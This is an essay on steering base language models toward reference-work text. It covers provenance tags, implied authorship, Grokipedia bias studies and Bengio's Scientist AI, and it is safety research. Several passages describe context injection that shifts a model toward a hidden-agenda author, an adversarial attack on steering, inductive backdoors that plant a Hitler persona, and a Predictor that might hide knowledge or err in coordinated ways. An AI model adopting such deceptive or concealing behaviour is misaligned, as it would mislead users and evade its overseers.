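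A reference-work prompt shifts most of the probability to encyclopedias and textbooks as the source of the text, and it also narrows what other sources could plausibly write next. Even a forum commenter who began with the chemical symbol for lead would probably continue with facts about lead for a sentence or two.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a version of the formula with only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. They point out that "whoever writes the context" controls the weights, and that a few Reddit-like sentences could shift them enough to put the model into a "Reddit mode".

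### A writer with a hidden agenda

Suppose the prompt is the encyclopedia heading "Leaded petrol". The model assigns a 99.9 percent probability to an ordinary contributor having written the text, and 0.1 percent to a writer whom a fuel company pays to defend the product. The numbers in this example are invented. The text then claims that scientists have discredited the studies linking leaded petrol to harm in children, and the paid writer is 100 times likelier than an ordinary contributor to write that. The odds on the paid writer rise from 1:999 to 100:999, or a probability of about 9 percent. A second passage dismisses the regulators as alarmists. If the paid writer is again 100 times likelier to write this, the probability rises to about 91 percent.

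Suppose also that the paid writer has an even chance of going on to urge readers to oppose a ban, and that an ordinary contributor would almost never do so. The probability the model gives to such an appeal is then about half the probability it gives to the author being the paid writer.

| Text so far | Odds on the paid writer | Weight | Chance of an appeal next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading only | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
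| Heading and one slanted passage | 100 to 999 | 9% | 4.5% |
| Heading and two slanted passages | 10,000 to 999 | 91% | 45% |

The genre of the prompt sets the probability a model initially gives to each kind of writer, and later text can overturn it. Improving the prompt therefore has a limited effect. A heading that left only a 0.001 percent probability that the writer was paid would delay the same result by exactly one passage.

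The calculation assumes that the second passage is new evidence. If it only restates the first, an ordinary contributor who wrote the first would probably write the second too, and the ratio would be far below 100.

It also matters who supplies the slanted passages. If the model writes them itself by sampling from the mixture, the weight on the paid writer does not rise on average. Most samples resemble an ordinary contributor's writing, which lowers the weight slightly, and the rare slanted samples raise it just enough to balance this. The chance that the weight ever reaches 91 percent in a single sample is at most about 0.11 percent. But a team that draws a hundred versions has roughly a 10 percent chance of getting at least one from the paid writer, and reviewers who keep the most convincing version may well pick that one. The weight can also jump at once if a user pastes a company's press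 release into the prompt or a scaffold adds search results to it, and requiring the prompt to begin like a reference work prevents neither.

### How closely networks follow the formula

The formula holds for any consistent set of probabilities that covers both texts and their sources. It is doubtful, though, that a network stores weights for possible sources and updates them by Bayes' rule. Andreas's toy network did track the kind of author it was imitating, but a large model might do something much messier, so the formula is best treated as an idealisation of what the model computes.

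Some results show how rough the fit can be. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 140 gigabytes of text. They put a label, called a control code, in front of every training sequence to mark the collection it came from. They could then give the model a sentence, measure how probable it was under each code, and use Bayes' rule to rank the codes. They gave every code the same starting weight, because weights based on the amount of text favoured the largest collections too heavily.

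When the prompt "Global warming is a lie." ended with a full stop, the top two sources were Reddit forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, they were forums for simple explanations and science. Part of this difference may be sensible, since a sentence without a full stop could continue with "that" or "according to". Still, a reader could hardly guess from the prompt that one punctuation mark had so much influence.

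Prompts can also influence a model's output too strongly. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a family of large models, measured the toxicity of text, meaning the probability that readers would find it rude or disrespectful enough to leave a conversation. The prompts were the first halves of sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), and the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. The paper links this to a common observation that large models are sometimes "overly-strongly influenced by their prompt". In the original sentences, which people had written, more toxic first halves tended to have slightly less toxic second halves (a correlation of −0.08), though this depends partly on how the researchers selected the sentences.

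If networks overreact in this way, an encyclopedia heading may make a model stick to encyclopedic writing more strongly than the formula implies, and a single slanted passage might raise the weight the model gives to the paid writer well past 9 percent.

### Observations and facts

Hubinger and colleagues call a prompt an observation conditional because it conditions on a text and never directly on a fact. They explain this with an example from earlier work, a system that predicts what a security camera will show. If the camera shows a diamond in a vault, the diamond may be there, or a thief may have taken it and put a screen in front of the lens. Asking for futures in which the camera shows a diamond gives both kinds. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that brings text into the training data, from someone posting it to a program collecting and filtering it.

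The heading "Leaded petrol" could therefore begin a careful entry, a vandalised one, a parody, or an entry that a novelist made up for a character to read. An AI, possibly a malign one, could also have written it. The model infers which of these most probably produced the words, and the result depends on what other information it has. Hubinger and colleagues use Hubinger himself as an example. Given a report that he was leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he was going home to his family. A model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake. So a prompt that leads a weak model to a harmless explanation could lead a model with more information to a stranger one.

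A model may continue a prompt for a serious reference work as a joke. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit a serious book and an April Fools' post equally well. They suggest adding observations that make a joke less likely, such as the book still being online on several days other than 1 April, technical reviews from other sources, and cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers. An ordinary entry on lead doesn't need this extra evidence. Even with these additions, the text could still be deceptive, because someone who wanted to deceive readers would try to supply the same evidence.

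Dates in a prompt also don't reliably have the effect that a reader would expect. Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of success in the American midterm elections in years that have no midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. They call this evidence preliminary, and the model is now old.

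### Provenance tags

Anyone can type "From the Encyclopaedia Britannica" at the top of a page, so those words appear in advertisements, jokes and homework as well as in the encyclopedia. A provenance tag is harder to imitate. Developers attach this label to each training text to record where it came from, such as its web address, publisher or date. If the program that collects the pages adds the address automatically, Britannica's address will almost always accompany text from Britannica's site. A model trained on these tags should therefore give nearly all the probability to text from that site when the tag appears in a prompt.

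Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting the date and address at random points in the training texts, with the two in random order, an idea they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. A user could then pause a text anywhere, open a new tag and see which address the model predicts. In the petrol example, this might reveal that the entry had begun to look like a page from the fuel company's site, but not that a paid writer was working on the encyclopedia's own site.

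A tag is still an observation, because someone could have faked or mislabelled it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to keeping training tags as genuine as they can, and to make that commitment obvious to the model, so that it never predicts deliberately mislabelled text. They think false tags in prompts should be harmless as long as none appear in training. A user could then label a prompt as a future article from a reliable site, even though no such article exists. This assumes the model learns how developers labelled the training data and does not start to predict how users label their prompts.

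### Control codes

Researchers have tested tags mostly by measuring the toxicity or accuracy of the output. The restriction is meant to control goal-directedness, which none of the studies below measures. A polite scam letter would get a low toxicity score, and a manipulative adviser could answer every trivia question correctly. The results can still show whether a label for the source changes what a model writes, and roughly how long the change lasts.

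CTRL's control codes changed its output. After the words "A knife", the code for horror stories led to a scene with a scream and a spider, and the code for product reviews led to "is a tool and this one does the job well". The prompt "Anarchism is" gives a more relevant example. With the Wikipedia code, the model defined the political philosophy and described its branches. With the code for books, it wrote as an advocate, calling anarchism "the only true and practical form of Socialism" and telling readers to wait patiently for better times. The Wikipedia version also credited Pierre-Joseph Proudhon with *The Poverty of Philosophy*, which Karl Marx wrote as an attack on him, so the code reproduced an encyclopedia's tone but not its accuracy.

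Made-up web addresses also worked. Keskar and colleagues wrote three CNN-style addresses for a story about an American president meeting a British prime minister, changing only the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush for 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018. These are selected examples, not measurements, but they show that a model can use the separate parts of a tag, including the date, in combinations it has never seen.

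Gehman and colleagues compared the toxicity of CTRL's output under its Wikipedia code and its code for general web text, with and without other text after the code. When the code was the only prompt, the Wikipedia code produced clearly less toxic text. They then added the first half of a sentence from the web, about twelve tokens on average, and sampled 25 continuations for each one. After innocuous half-sentences, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 44 percent with the Wikipedia code and 50 percent with the web code. After toxic half-sentences, it was 82 percent with the Wikipedia code and 85 percent with the web code.

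A dozen tokens removed most of the code's advantage, much as the two slanted passages do in the petrol example. The test was hard, since few of these half-sentences would appear in an encyclopedia and the restriction would forbid many of them as prompts. But a long entry on a political dispute may well include a quotation of that length, and the model then has to continue from it.

Gehman and colleagues also tried a label that directly described the text they wanted. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, further on documents marked as toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic mark before each prompt. For innocuous prompts, this lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 48 to 44 percent. Further training on only non-toxic documents, with no label in the prompt, lowered it much more, to 23 percent.

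### Web addresses in current training

Recent work has revived the idea with larger collections of text, mainly to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name above each document for the first 90 percent of training, then left it out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without it. They calculated the training loss only on the document, so the model learned to use the site name but not to predict it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50 percent more text.

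Gao and colleagues then used the site names to steer the output. They drew 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens, with Wikipedia's address as the only prompt, and scored them for toxicity with an automatic classifier. They report that toxicity was several times lower than in samples generated without an address. The address also reduced toxicity in a model trained without tags, though by less, presumably because addresses appear in ordinary web text too.

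This is the most direct evidence that a reference-work label makes output milder. However, the prompt ended with the address, so the test resembles the condition in which CTRL's Wikipedia code also did well. It doesn't show whether a model trained on site names would still produce milder output if a hostile half-sentence followed the label.

The address also affected accuracy. Gao and colleagues gave the model questions from four standard tests, without worked examples, and compared the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

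| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The model's knowledge was the same in every row, so the differences come from its predictions of what each kind of page would contain. The differences are modest on three of the tests and larger on CommonsenseQA, where the two sites' scores are 7.3 points apart.

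Gao and colleagues invented a web address for each test, such as one for a "fact quiz master". Adding these addresses to the prompts raised the average score of the model trained with site names from 56.7 to 57.2, but hardly changed the ordinary model's score. The model trained with site names therefore responded to plausible names even though the sites didn't exist, as one would expect if a tag is only an observation.

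Replacing every address with a random string during training gave the same average score as using real addresses. This suggests that the training benefit comes from knowing which documents belong together, regardless of what the label means. But a user who wants to steer the model with an invented name needs that name to be meaningful. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, and they did not study how site names interact with post-training.

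Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of tag in 1.5-billion-parameter models. Full web addresses sped up training, but quality scores and labels for topic and format did not. Fan's team could not reproduce the gain in test scores that Gao and colleagues reported for their two-stage method, possibly because Fan's team used different training data and tests.

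Simply adding a tag did little to steer the model. GPT-4o, a separate model, rated continuations of 50 history prompts from 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence and correctness. With Britannica's web address, the average rating went from 5.70 to 5.80, which is within the noise. With a label for a knowledge article about history, it went from 5.35 to 5.23.

The ratings improved when Fan and colleagues amplified the tag. At each token, they took the model's scores with and without the tag and exaggerated the difference by a factor $\gamma$:

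$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{\text{no tag}} + \gamma\,(\text{score}_{\text{tag}} - \text{score}_{\text{no tag}})$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary tagging, and setting it to 2 roughly counts the tag's evidence twice. At 1.5, the average rating was 6.73 with Britannica's address and 7.15 with the knowledge-article label.

Amplification can also damage the content. When the tag was the address of a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" by crediting the city with the discovery of insulin and the X-ray, which were discovered in Toronto and Würzburg. When the tag was a label for a fashion blog and $\gamma$ was 4, the model wrote that Julius Caesar's killers struck because "he wore too much jewelry". Fan and colleagues warn that the amplified scores no longer form a faithful probability distribution. One argument for the restriction's safety is that a model ranks continuations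 by how likely they are, but an amplified model ranks them partly by how strongly they resemble the tag.

According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), the site name in a web address usually indicates the text's format and quality, and the rest of the address usually indicates its topic. The paper found that training with site names alone helped, but less than training with full addresses. Gao and colleagues, however, found almost no difference between the two. The site name is the more useful part for restricting a prompt to reference works, because it indicates the genre.

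Training a model with tags has a drawback when the user leaves them out. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with text from artificial grammars, where the researchers knew the hidden source of every sequence. Models trained with tags were worse at inferring the source from a short prompt without one, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. So a model that has learned to rely on tags may be less able to infer the source from a brief encyclopedia heading alone. Supplying the tag as well as the heading should help.

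*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large, openly released model trained on texts that each began with a readable line of tags giving the content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. The developers added the tags to make training more efficient, but a base model trained this way would also have labels for books and papers that a prompt could use.

### A label that later text cannot rewrite

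These tags sit in the same stream as the text, so later passages can outweigh them. Castillo and colleagues built a model of about 3 billion parameters with a second input that avoids this. The input describes the upcoming text, drawing on 844 groups of features such as topics and styles. The part of the network that writes text can read this description but cannot change it. A user who sets the description by hand replaces the weights $p(\text{source} \mid \text{prompt})$ in the formula with a fixed choice.

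Castillo and colleagues tested the new model by steering it towards a concept and then adding text that an automated opponent had written to undo the steering. The model kept 92 percent of the steering effect. Two other models of similar size, steered by an ordinary instruction in the prompt, kept 26 and 19 percent. An older model with extra training to follow such steering in its prompt is a fairer comparison, and it kept 73 to 85 percent. Under a stronger attack, the new model kept 81 percent and the older one kept 33 to 42 percent. The new model did slightly worse than the older one on most general tests, which the researchers attribute to repeating a small training set nearly ten times.

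The protection works only if someone sets the description. Otherwise, the model predicts the description of each new stretch from the text so far, and Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to exploit this. The description also fixes only what its features cover. Even if a user kept it at "encyclopedia article about fuel" for the whole entry, the slanted passages would still shift probability from ordinary contributors to the paid writer, unless one of the 844 groups distinguished the two kinds of author.

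## The author implied by a reference text

Requiring a model to write in the form of an encyclopedia article doesn't specify who the article's author is. An entry on lead contains no "I" and no requests to the reader, but someone decided to mention Roman water pipes, to put the paragraph on poisoning after the one on batteries, and to leave out a lawsuit. A model that predicts the entry well has to predict those decisions too. This is the simplest way for an agent to get back into text that seems to have none.

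### The writer behind impersonal prose

In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), the American critic Wayne Booth called this hidden writer the implied author. Booth noticed that Henry Fielding comes across as a different man in each of his novels. In one he worries about public affairs and the ambition of powerful men, in another he jokes with the reader, and by *Amelia* he has turned solemn. Fielding wrote all of them, so the person a reader gets to know in each book can't simply be Fielding. Readers infer the implied author's knowledge, values and purposes from the choices that make up the book, and those inferences may be quite wrong about the real writer.

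Booth argued that novelists can disguise themselves in their novels but can't disappear from them. Even a novel with no noticeable narrator leaves the reader with a picture of someone who decides what to show. He was responding to a view, common among critics of his time, that good novelists keep themselves out of their novels.

The idea of an implied author needs some adjusting for reference works. A Wikipedia entry may have hundreds of writers, and the figure a reader infers from it may match none of them. A table of physical constants gives a reader almost no sense of an author, even though someone chose the units. A language model is in much the same position as Booth's reader, because it has only the writers' words from which to infer an author.

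### Diderot's cross-references

Denis Diderot described in print the agenda of the *Encyclopédie*, a French encyclopedia he edited, which began to appear in 1751 under royal censorship. In the fifth volume, in 1755, he used the entry on the word "encyclopedia" to explain how the cross-references worked. Many just sent readers to related articles. Others, he wrote, set the principles of one article against those of another, to undermine opinions that the editors would not dare to insult openly. If a national prejudice called for respect, its own article should present it respectfully, but a cross-reference should lead readers to articles where sound principles supported the opposite view. Diderot expected this to work quickly on good minds, and he thought a good dictionary ought to change the common way of thinking.

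He also admitted to jokes. He noted that one article follows some pompous praise with the words "see Hood", and the article on hoods describes a long quarrel among Franciscan friars over the shape of their hoods.

It can be very hard to tell which references Diderot had in mind. The article on cannibals, by a priest called Mallet, ends by sending readers to "Eucharist", "Communion" and "Altar". Just before this, Mallet explains that pagans misunderstood communion and falsely accused the early Christians of eating human flesh. The references could therefore be ordinary ones, though they look like a joke about eating the body of Christ, and nothing in the article shows which they are.

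Someone who read the *Encyclopédie* one article at a time could find little to object to, because much of its purpose lay in the links between articles. A program that applied the form and stance tests to a model's output one entry at a time would also miss a purpose that lay in the links between entries. Most people today would call Diderot's cause good, but he still chose words for their effect on French opinion.

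### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Comparing Wikipedia with Grokipedia makes it possible to measure this. The company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, and its Grok model writes the articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that much of Grokipedia derives closely from Wikipedia. Tens of thousands of people therefore have two biographies in the same genre, often with the same facts, by different writers.

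The writers differ in the sources they choose. Grokipedia cites many more sites that Wikipedia's editors class as unreliable. It has dozens of citations to sites like Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, and Infowars, which publishes conspiracy theories. The writers also differ in tone. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared pages on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found that both encyclopedias described largely the same people and the same relations between them. They differed mainly in their evaluative language, and Grokipedia more often framed events in terms of conflict and morality.

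Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, came close to measuring the implied author directly. They gave each sentence of a politician's biography to a classifier, a program that estimated the probability that "the author of this text" supports conservatives, and the probability that the author supports liberals. Grokipedia and Wikipedia both report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against abortion in 2019, but Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost exactly one for Grokipedia's sentence and almost exactly zero for Wikipedia's.

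A biography's lean is the average probability for conservatives minus the average for liberals. The table shows how Grokipedia's biographies differed from Wikipedia's in February 2026.

| | 572 Republicans | 590 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies further right on Grokipedia | 89% | 53% |
| Average change in lean | +0.126 | +0.001 |
| Change in probability that author supports conservatives | +0.129 | +0.044 |
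| Change in probability that author supports liberals | +0.002 | +0.043 |

Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, rather than simply favouring Republicans. For 1,022 politicians, they compared the lean of the biographies with a left–right score based on votes in Congress. Grokipedia's lean rose about twice as steeply with that score as Wikipedia's did, so the most liberal politicians' biographies moved left and the most conservative politicians' moved right. If they are right, Grokipedia has no single implied author, and changing the heading is enough to bring in a different one.

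The researchers also checked whether the encyclopedia served the electoral aims of its owner, Elon Musk. His political action committee spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without his money, a difference well within the noise. So a text can read as though its author takes sides even if no one planned the slant for a particular race, or perhaps at all.

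Koch and Posztos warn that their classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing someone else's position. The sentence describing DeWine as a longstanding opponent of abortion is true, so any slant lies in the decision to include it at that point.

Readers given a definition of neutrality still disagree about what counts as biased. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used four language models to rate 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. The models rated 39 percent of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7 percent of the Wikipedia articles as biased, and every model found more bias in Grokipedia, including Grok itself. But DeepSeek's model rated 86.9 percent of all the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25 percent neutral. The ranking of the two encyclopedias therefore looks fairly solid, but whether a given article implies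 an author who takes a side depends a good deal on the reader.

Grok is a post-trained model run by a company with its own views on Wikipedia, so these studies don't show how a base model would continue an encyclopedia heading. They do show that the genre doesn't determine the author's values.

### Whether models represent an author

All of this would matter less if a model predicted encyclopedia text without representing a writer. Andreas argued in 2022 that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers a rough and partial version of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these inferences then affect what it writes, much as a person's intentions affect what they say.

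The argument starts from a simple account of where text comes from. A person has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, which lead to an intention $I$ to communicate something, which leads to an utterance $U$:

$$(B, D) \rightarrow I \rightarrow U$$

The training data contain only $U$, so a model can only infer the earlier steps. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and continues with "sentient". Hardly anyone believes this, so general knowledge about rutabagas isn't enough to continue the text plausibly. The model also has to infer what else a person who believes it would believe.

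The toy encyclopedia and the product reviews described earlier are part of the evidence for both claims, but they provide little evidence about purposes, because the toy authors differed only in what they believed and the reviewers only in whether they liked the product. Andreas also shows how easily models of that time failed to keep the author consistent. One wrote that the speaker had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always used to make it for them. Andreas allows, too, that some text, such as the output of automatic processes, has no intention behind it for a model to infer.

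Larger models can infer much more about a writer when asked. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for personal details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

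This shows that the information is available to a model, but answering a question about a writer is a different task from continuing the writer's text. Reddit comments also contain many personal details that an encyclopedia's editors would remove.

More surprisingly, training on text with almost no personal detail can change the voice in which a model writes about other subjects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (December 2025) trained a model to give outdated names for bird species, taken from a nineteenth-century work. When asked about other subjects, the model often answered as though it were living in the nineteenth century, and it once named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A list of bird names would nevertheless pass all four tests for non-agentic text.

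In another experiment from the same work, the researchers trained a model on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, none of which identifies him on its own. The model took on the persona of Hitler and gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Training on harmless statements thus produced a speaker with goals, although the statements were answers to personal questions rather than reference prose.

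Both experiments used fine-tuning, further training on a fairly small set of examples. Its effects carry over into new conversations, whereas a prompt affects only the text that follows it. A prompt made of old bird names might well lead a model to continue in the style of an old handbook, but Betley and colleagues' result doesn't measure that. It is also unclear whether the model inferred an author or just a date.

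There is decent evidence that models infer who is likely to be writing, and some evidence that they can do this from very dry text alone. We still lack an experiment in which a model infers a writer's hidden purpose from neutral prose and then writes in accordance with it.

### Three writers of the same entry

Here is the opening of an invented encyclopedia entry:

> The Tarrow Dam is a concrete gravity dam, 74 metres high, completed in 1962. It supplies drinking water to

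Suppose an engineer wrote a reference entry on a dam only to inform readers, because she likes dams and wants people to know about this one. Or suppose a campaigner wrote it to persuade readers that the dam should be demolished. Or suppose the author was an employee of the company that runs the dam. The company needs its licence renewed in the spring, and she expects the licensing officials to look the dam up. She wants the company to get the licence, and she cares what readers believe only if it helps with that.

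Even the engineer is goal-directed, because she wants the reader to understand the dam. If the model represents her in any detail, premise 3 of the argument for the restriction is false for her entry.

But the engineer fits the weaker premise, that the model simulates a harmless author. Her goal is for the reader to understand, and a false or misleading sentence would set her back. She doesn't need the reader to do anything else, and she has nothing to gain from money, influence or staying in charge of the entry. A model that simulated her with superhuman skill would write an extremely clear entry about a dam. Many reference writers are probably close enough to her, and editors catch some of those who aren't. This is probably the best case for the restriction.

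All three of them could have written the opening word for word. In the mixture formula from the discussion of reference-work prompts, a prompt that every source is equally likely to produce leaves their weights unchanged. The dam prompt makes novelists and forum commenters unlikely, but it doesn't help distinguish the engineer from the employee, whose relative weights remain what they are among people who write entries about dams. This could be a problem for an obscure dam, because the operating company has more reason than most to write an entry about it.

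If they all wrote the same text, it wouldn't matter which of them the model was predicting. The harm comes where their texts differ. Suppose inspectors found a crack in the dam in 1987. The engineer gives it a sentence, the campaigner gives it a section, and the employee leaves it out. Her entry contains no false statements and no hint of advocacy, so someone who reads only her entry has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

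A user who knows about the crack can partly remedy this by adding a sentence about it to the prompt. The employee would be unlikely to write that sentence, so the model gives less weight to her being the author. But this works only for inconvenient facts the user already knows, and a clever employee might mention a small crack to seem candid. A user asking about the dam can also look for the inspectors' report, but there is no equivalent for a textbook from 2067.

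The danger of a slanted entry depends on the writer's skill as well as the writer's aim. People have lived with slanted entries for as long as there have been encyclopedias, and a company's employee can do only limited harm with a paragraph about a dam. The danger is more serious if the writer is far more capable and has an aim beyond slanting the entry. Such a writer would most likely be an AI.

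### Scientist AI

Another reply is to train a system to estimate what is true of the dam rather than what a writer would say about it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is now trying to build it.

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, starts from the same problem as this section. People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model that learns from their text learns how they pursue goals through language, along with any facts. Even when a statement is false, it is true that someone made it, as when Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth.

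*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method, which works roughly as follows.

1. Software goes through the raw text and rewrites it as records of two kinds, a step they call contextualization. Direct measurements, the results of running code, and proven statements go into a reserved form, the factual syntax. Everything else becomes a communication act, with its source and date attached. One of their examples records that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Even "Hello!" becomes a record that a certain person said "Hello!".
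2. For every record that someone claimed something, the system adds the claim itself, in factual syntax, as an unknown. "The Earth is accelerating upward" is now a statement that might be true, and its truth is one possible explanation of why the Society wrote it. Other explanations can compete with it.
3. A neural network, the Predictor, starts from random numbers and learns to estimate how probable each statement is, given the records. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad set of theories about the world and updating on all the data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output might be 0.05. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor judges each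 of them.
4. Nothing that happens after the system releases a prediction affects the training that produced it. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. LawZero's illustration is a footballer playing for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Training that rewarded a Predictor for how its forecasts turned out after release could teach it something similar, so the design forbids this.
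5. Before the system answers a user, the Predictor estimates how likely the answer is to cause harm, compared with giving no answer. If a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, the Predictor might put the chance that they work at 55 percent, and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30 percent. The system would then decline to answer.

In the dam example, the system would treat the company's entry as a record that an encyclopedia described the dam in a certain way in a certain year, and the inspectors' report as another record. A user could ask how probable it is that the dam has a crack, and the answer would depend on both records. The employee's silence would be evidence about the employee, and perhaps slight evidence about the crack, but the system would have no reason to keep silent too.

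This goes further than the provenance tags described earlier, because a model given those tags still continues a text as its source would. In Scientist AI, the source is part of the evidence the model uses to answer a question about the world.

The design also brings back something very like the restriction to reference works. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might need only two rules. Users would have to ask questions in "fact mode", the form that contextualization reserves for known information, and they could not ask how agents would behave. These rules are close to the form test and the subject-matter test. But fact mode would be a more reliable sign of known information than the tone of an encyclopedia, which anyone on the web can adopt, because the developers would let only measurements, computations and proofs appear as established facts in Scientist AI's training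 data.

### The safety argument

Training might still accidentally produce a Predictor with aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because to do serious harm, such a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm on many safety questions in a coordinated way. Very few of the possible Predictors do this, and consequence-invariant training does not directly favor them.

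They turn this into a bound on the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor:

$$\text{chance of a dangerous Predictor} \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The definition of $R_{\text{shell}}$ sorts the possible Predictors into bands by how well they do on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of randomly initialised Predictors that would be dangerous in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. With invented figures, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training can make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is no more than one in a million.

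The multiplication is simple, but Bengio and colleagues give only informal reasons to expect both numbers to be small, and the case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is more open to challenge. Training networks to predict well selects strongly among them, and it could favour an internal planning procedure that happens to come with dangerous errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and count it as accidental enrichment, which must be limited for their argument to work.

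The bound also does not cover harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, from people who misuse an honest Predictor, or from agents that someone builds on top of one.

### What has been tested

As of November 2026, there seem to be no published results from a working Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization has to achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. LawZero has published an experiment on a different subject, in which existing language models detected which sentence researchers had tampered with inside the network.

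The Canadian and German governments have committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a rather promotional piece from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would first be used to monitor other AI systems and block actions that look too risky.

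Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the statement that the Earth is flat. They expect an ordinary model to start repeating it, and a model trained on contextualized data to learn only that many people claim it. Researchers could turn this thought experiment into a useful small test by comparing two small models on a less settled question. Bengio and colleagues also think that further training an existing language model on contextualized data could provide some early evidence, although the real Predictor is not supposed to start from an existing model.

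### What it would need to work

Somebody has to sort the records into factual statements and communication acts, and the examples show that this will be hard. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Bengio and colleagues say that scientific theories someone has communicated should be recorded as communication acts, so that the system isn't bound to accept the current consensus. Both positions are reasonable, but a statement about smoking in a medical journal can't be filed under both categories. Bengio and colleagues recommend filing most things as communication acts when in doubt, which is cautious but leaves fewer established facts to learn from.

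Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly everything in the data will be something that somebody said. The system must learn from measurements and proofs what it means for a statement to be true, then apply this to subjects like history and politics, where it will have seen few statements marked as facts. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because a single fact can explain what many sources wrote more simply than a separate story for each source. They say this is an assumption that experiments will have to check. The assumption is most plausible when the sources are independent. Much of Grokipedia derives from Wikipedia, so when the two agree about a politician, they often don't provide two separate pieces of evidence.

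The choice of data raises Diderot's problem again. A collection of accurate records could still mislead if someone had left out the inspectors' reports for a certain class of dams. The design lets the Predictor reason about why a record ended up in the collection, which should help, but the guarantees assume that nobody has chosen the data to steer the outcome. Bengio and colleagues think such steering would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they set aside deliberate attacks of this kind.

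Another problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has worked out internally. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Bengio and colleagues admit that some of what the network has learned might never be put into words. They argue that a hidden planner would either leave traces in the explanations or have to make the kind of coordinated errors that the bound makes improbable. The second half of that argument depends on $C_{\text{bad}}$ being small, so it isn't independent support.

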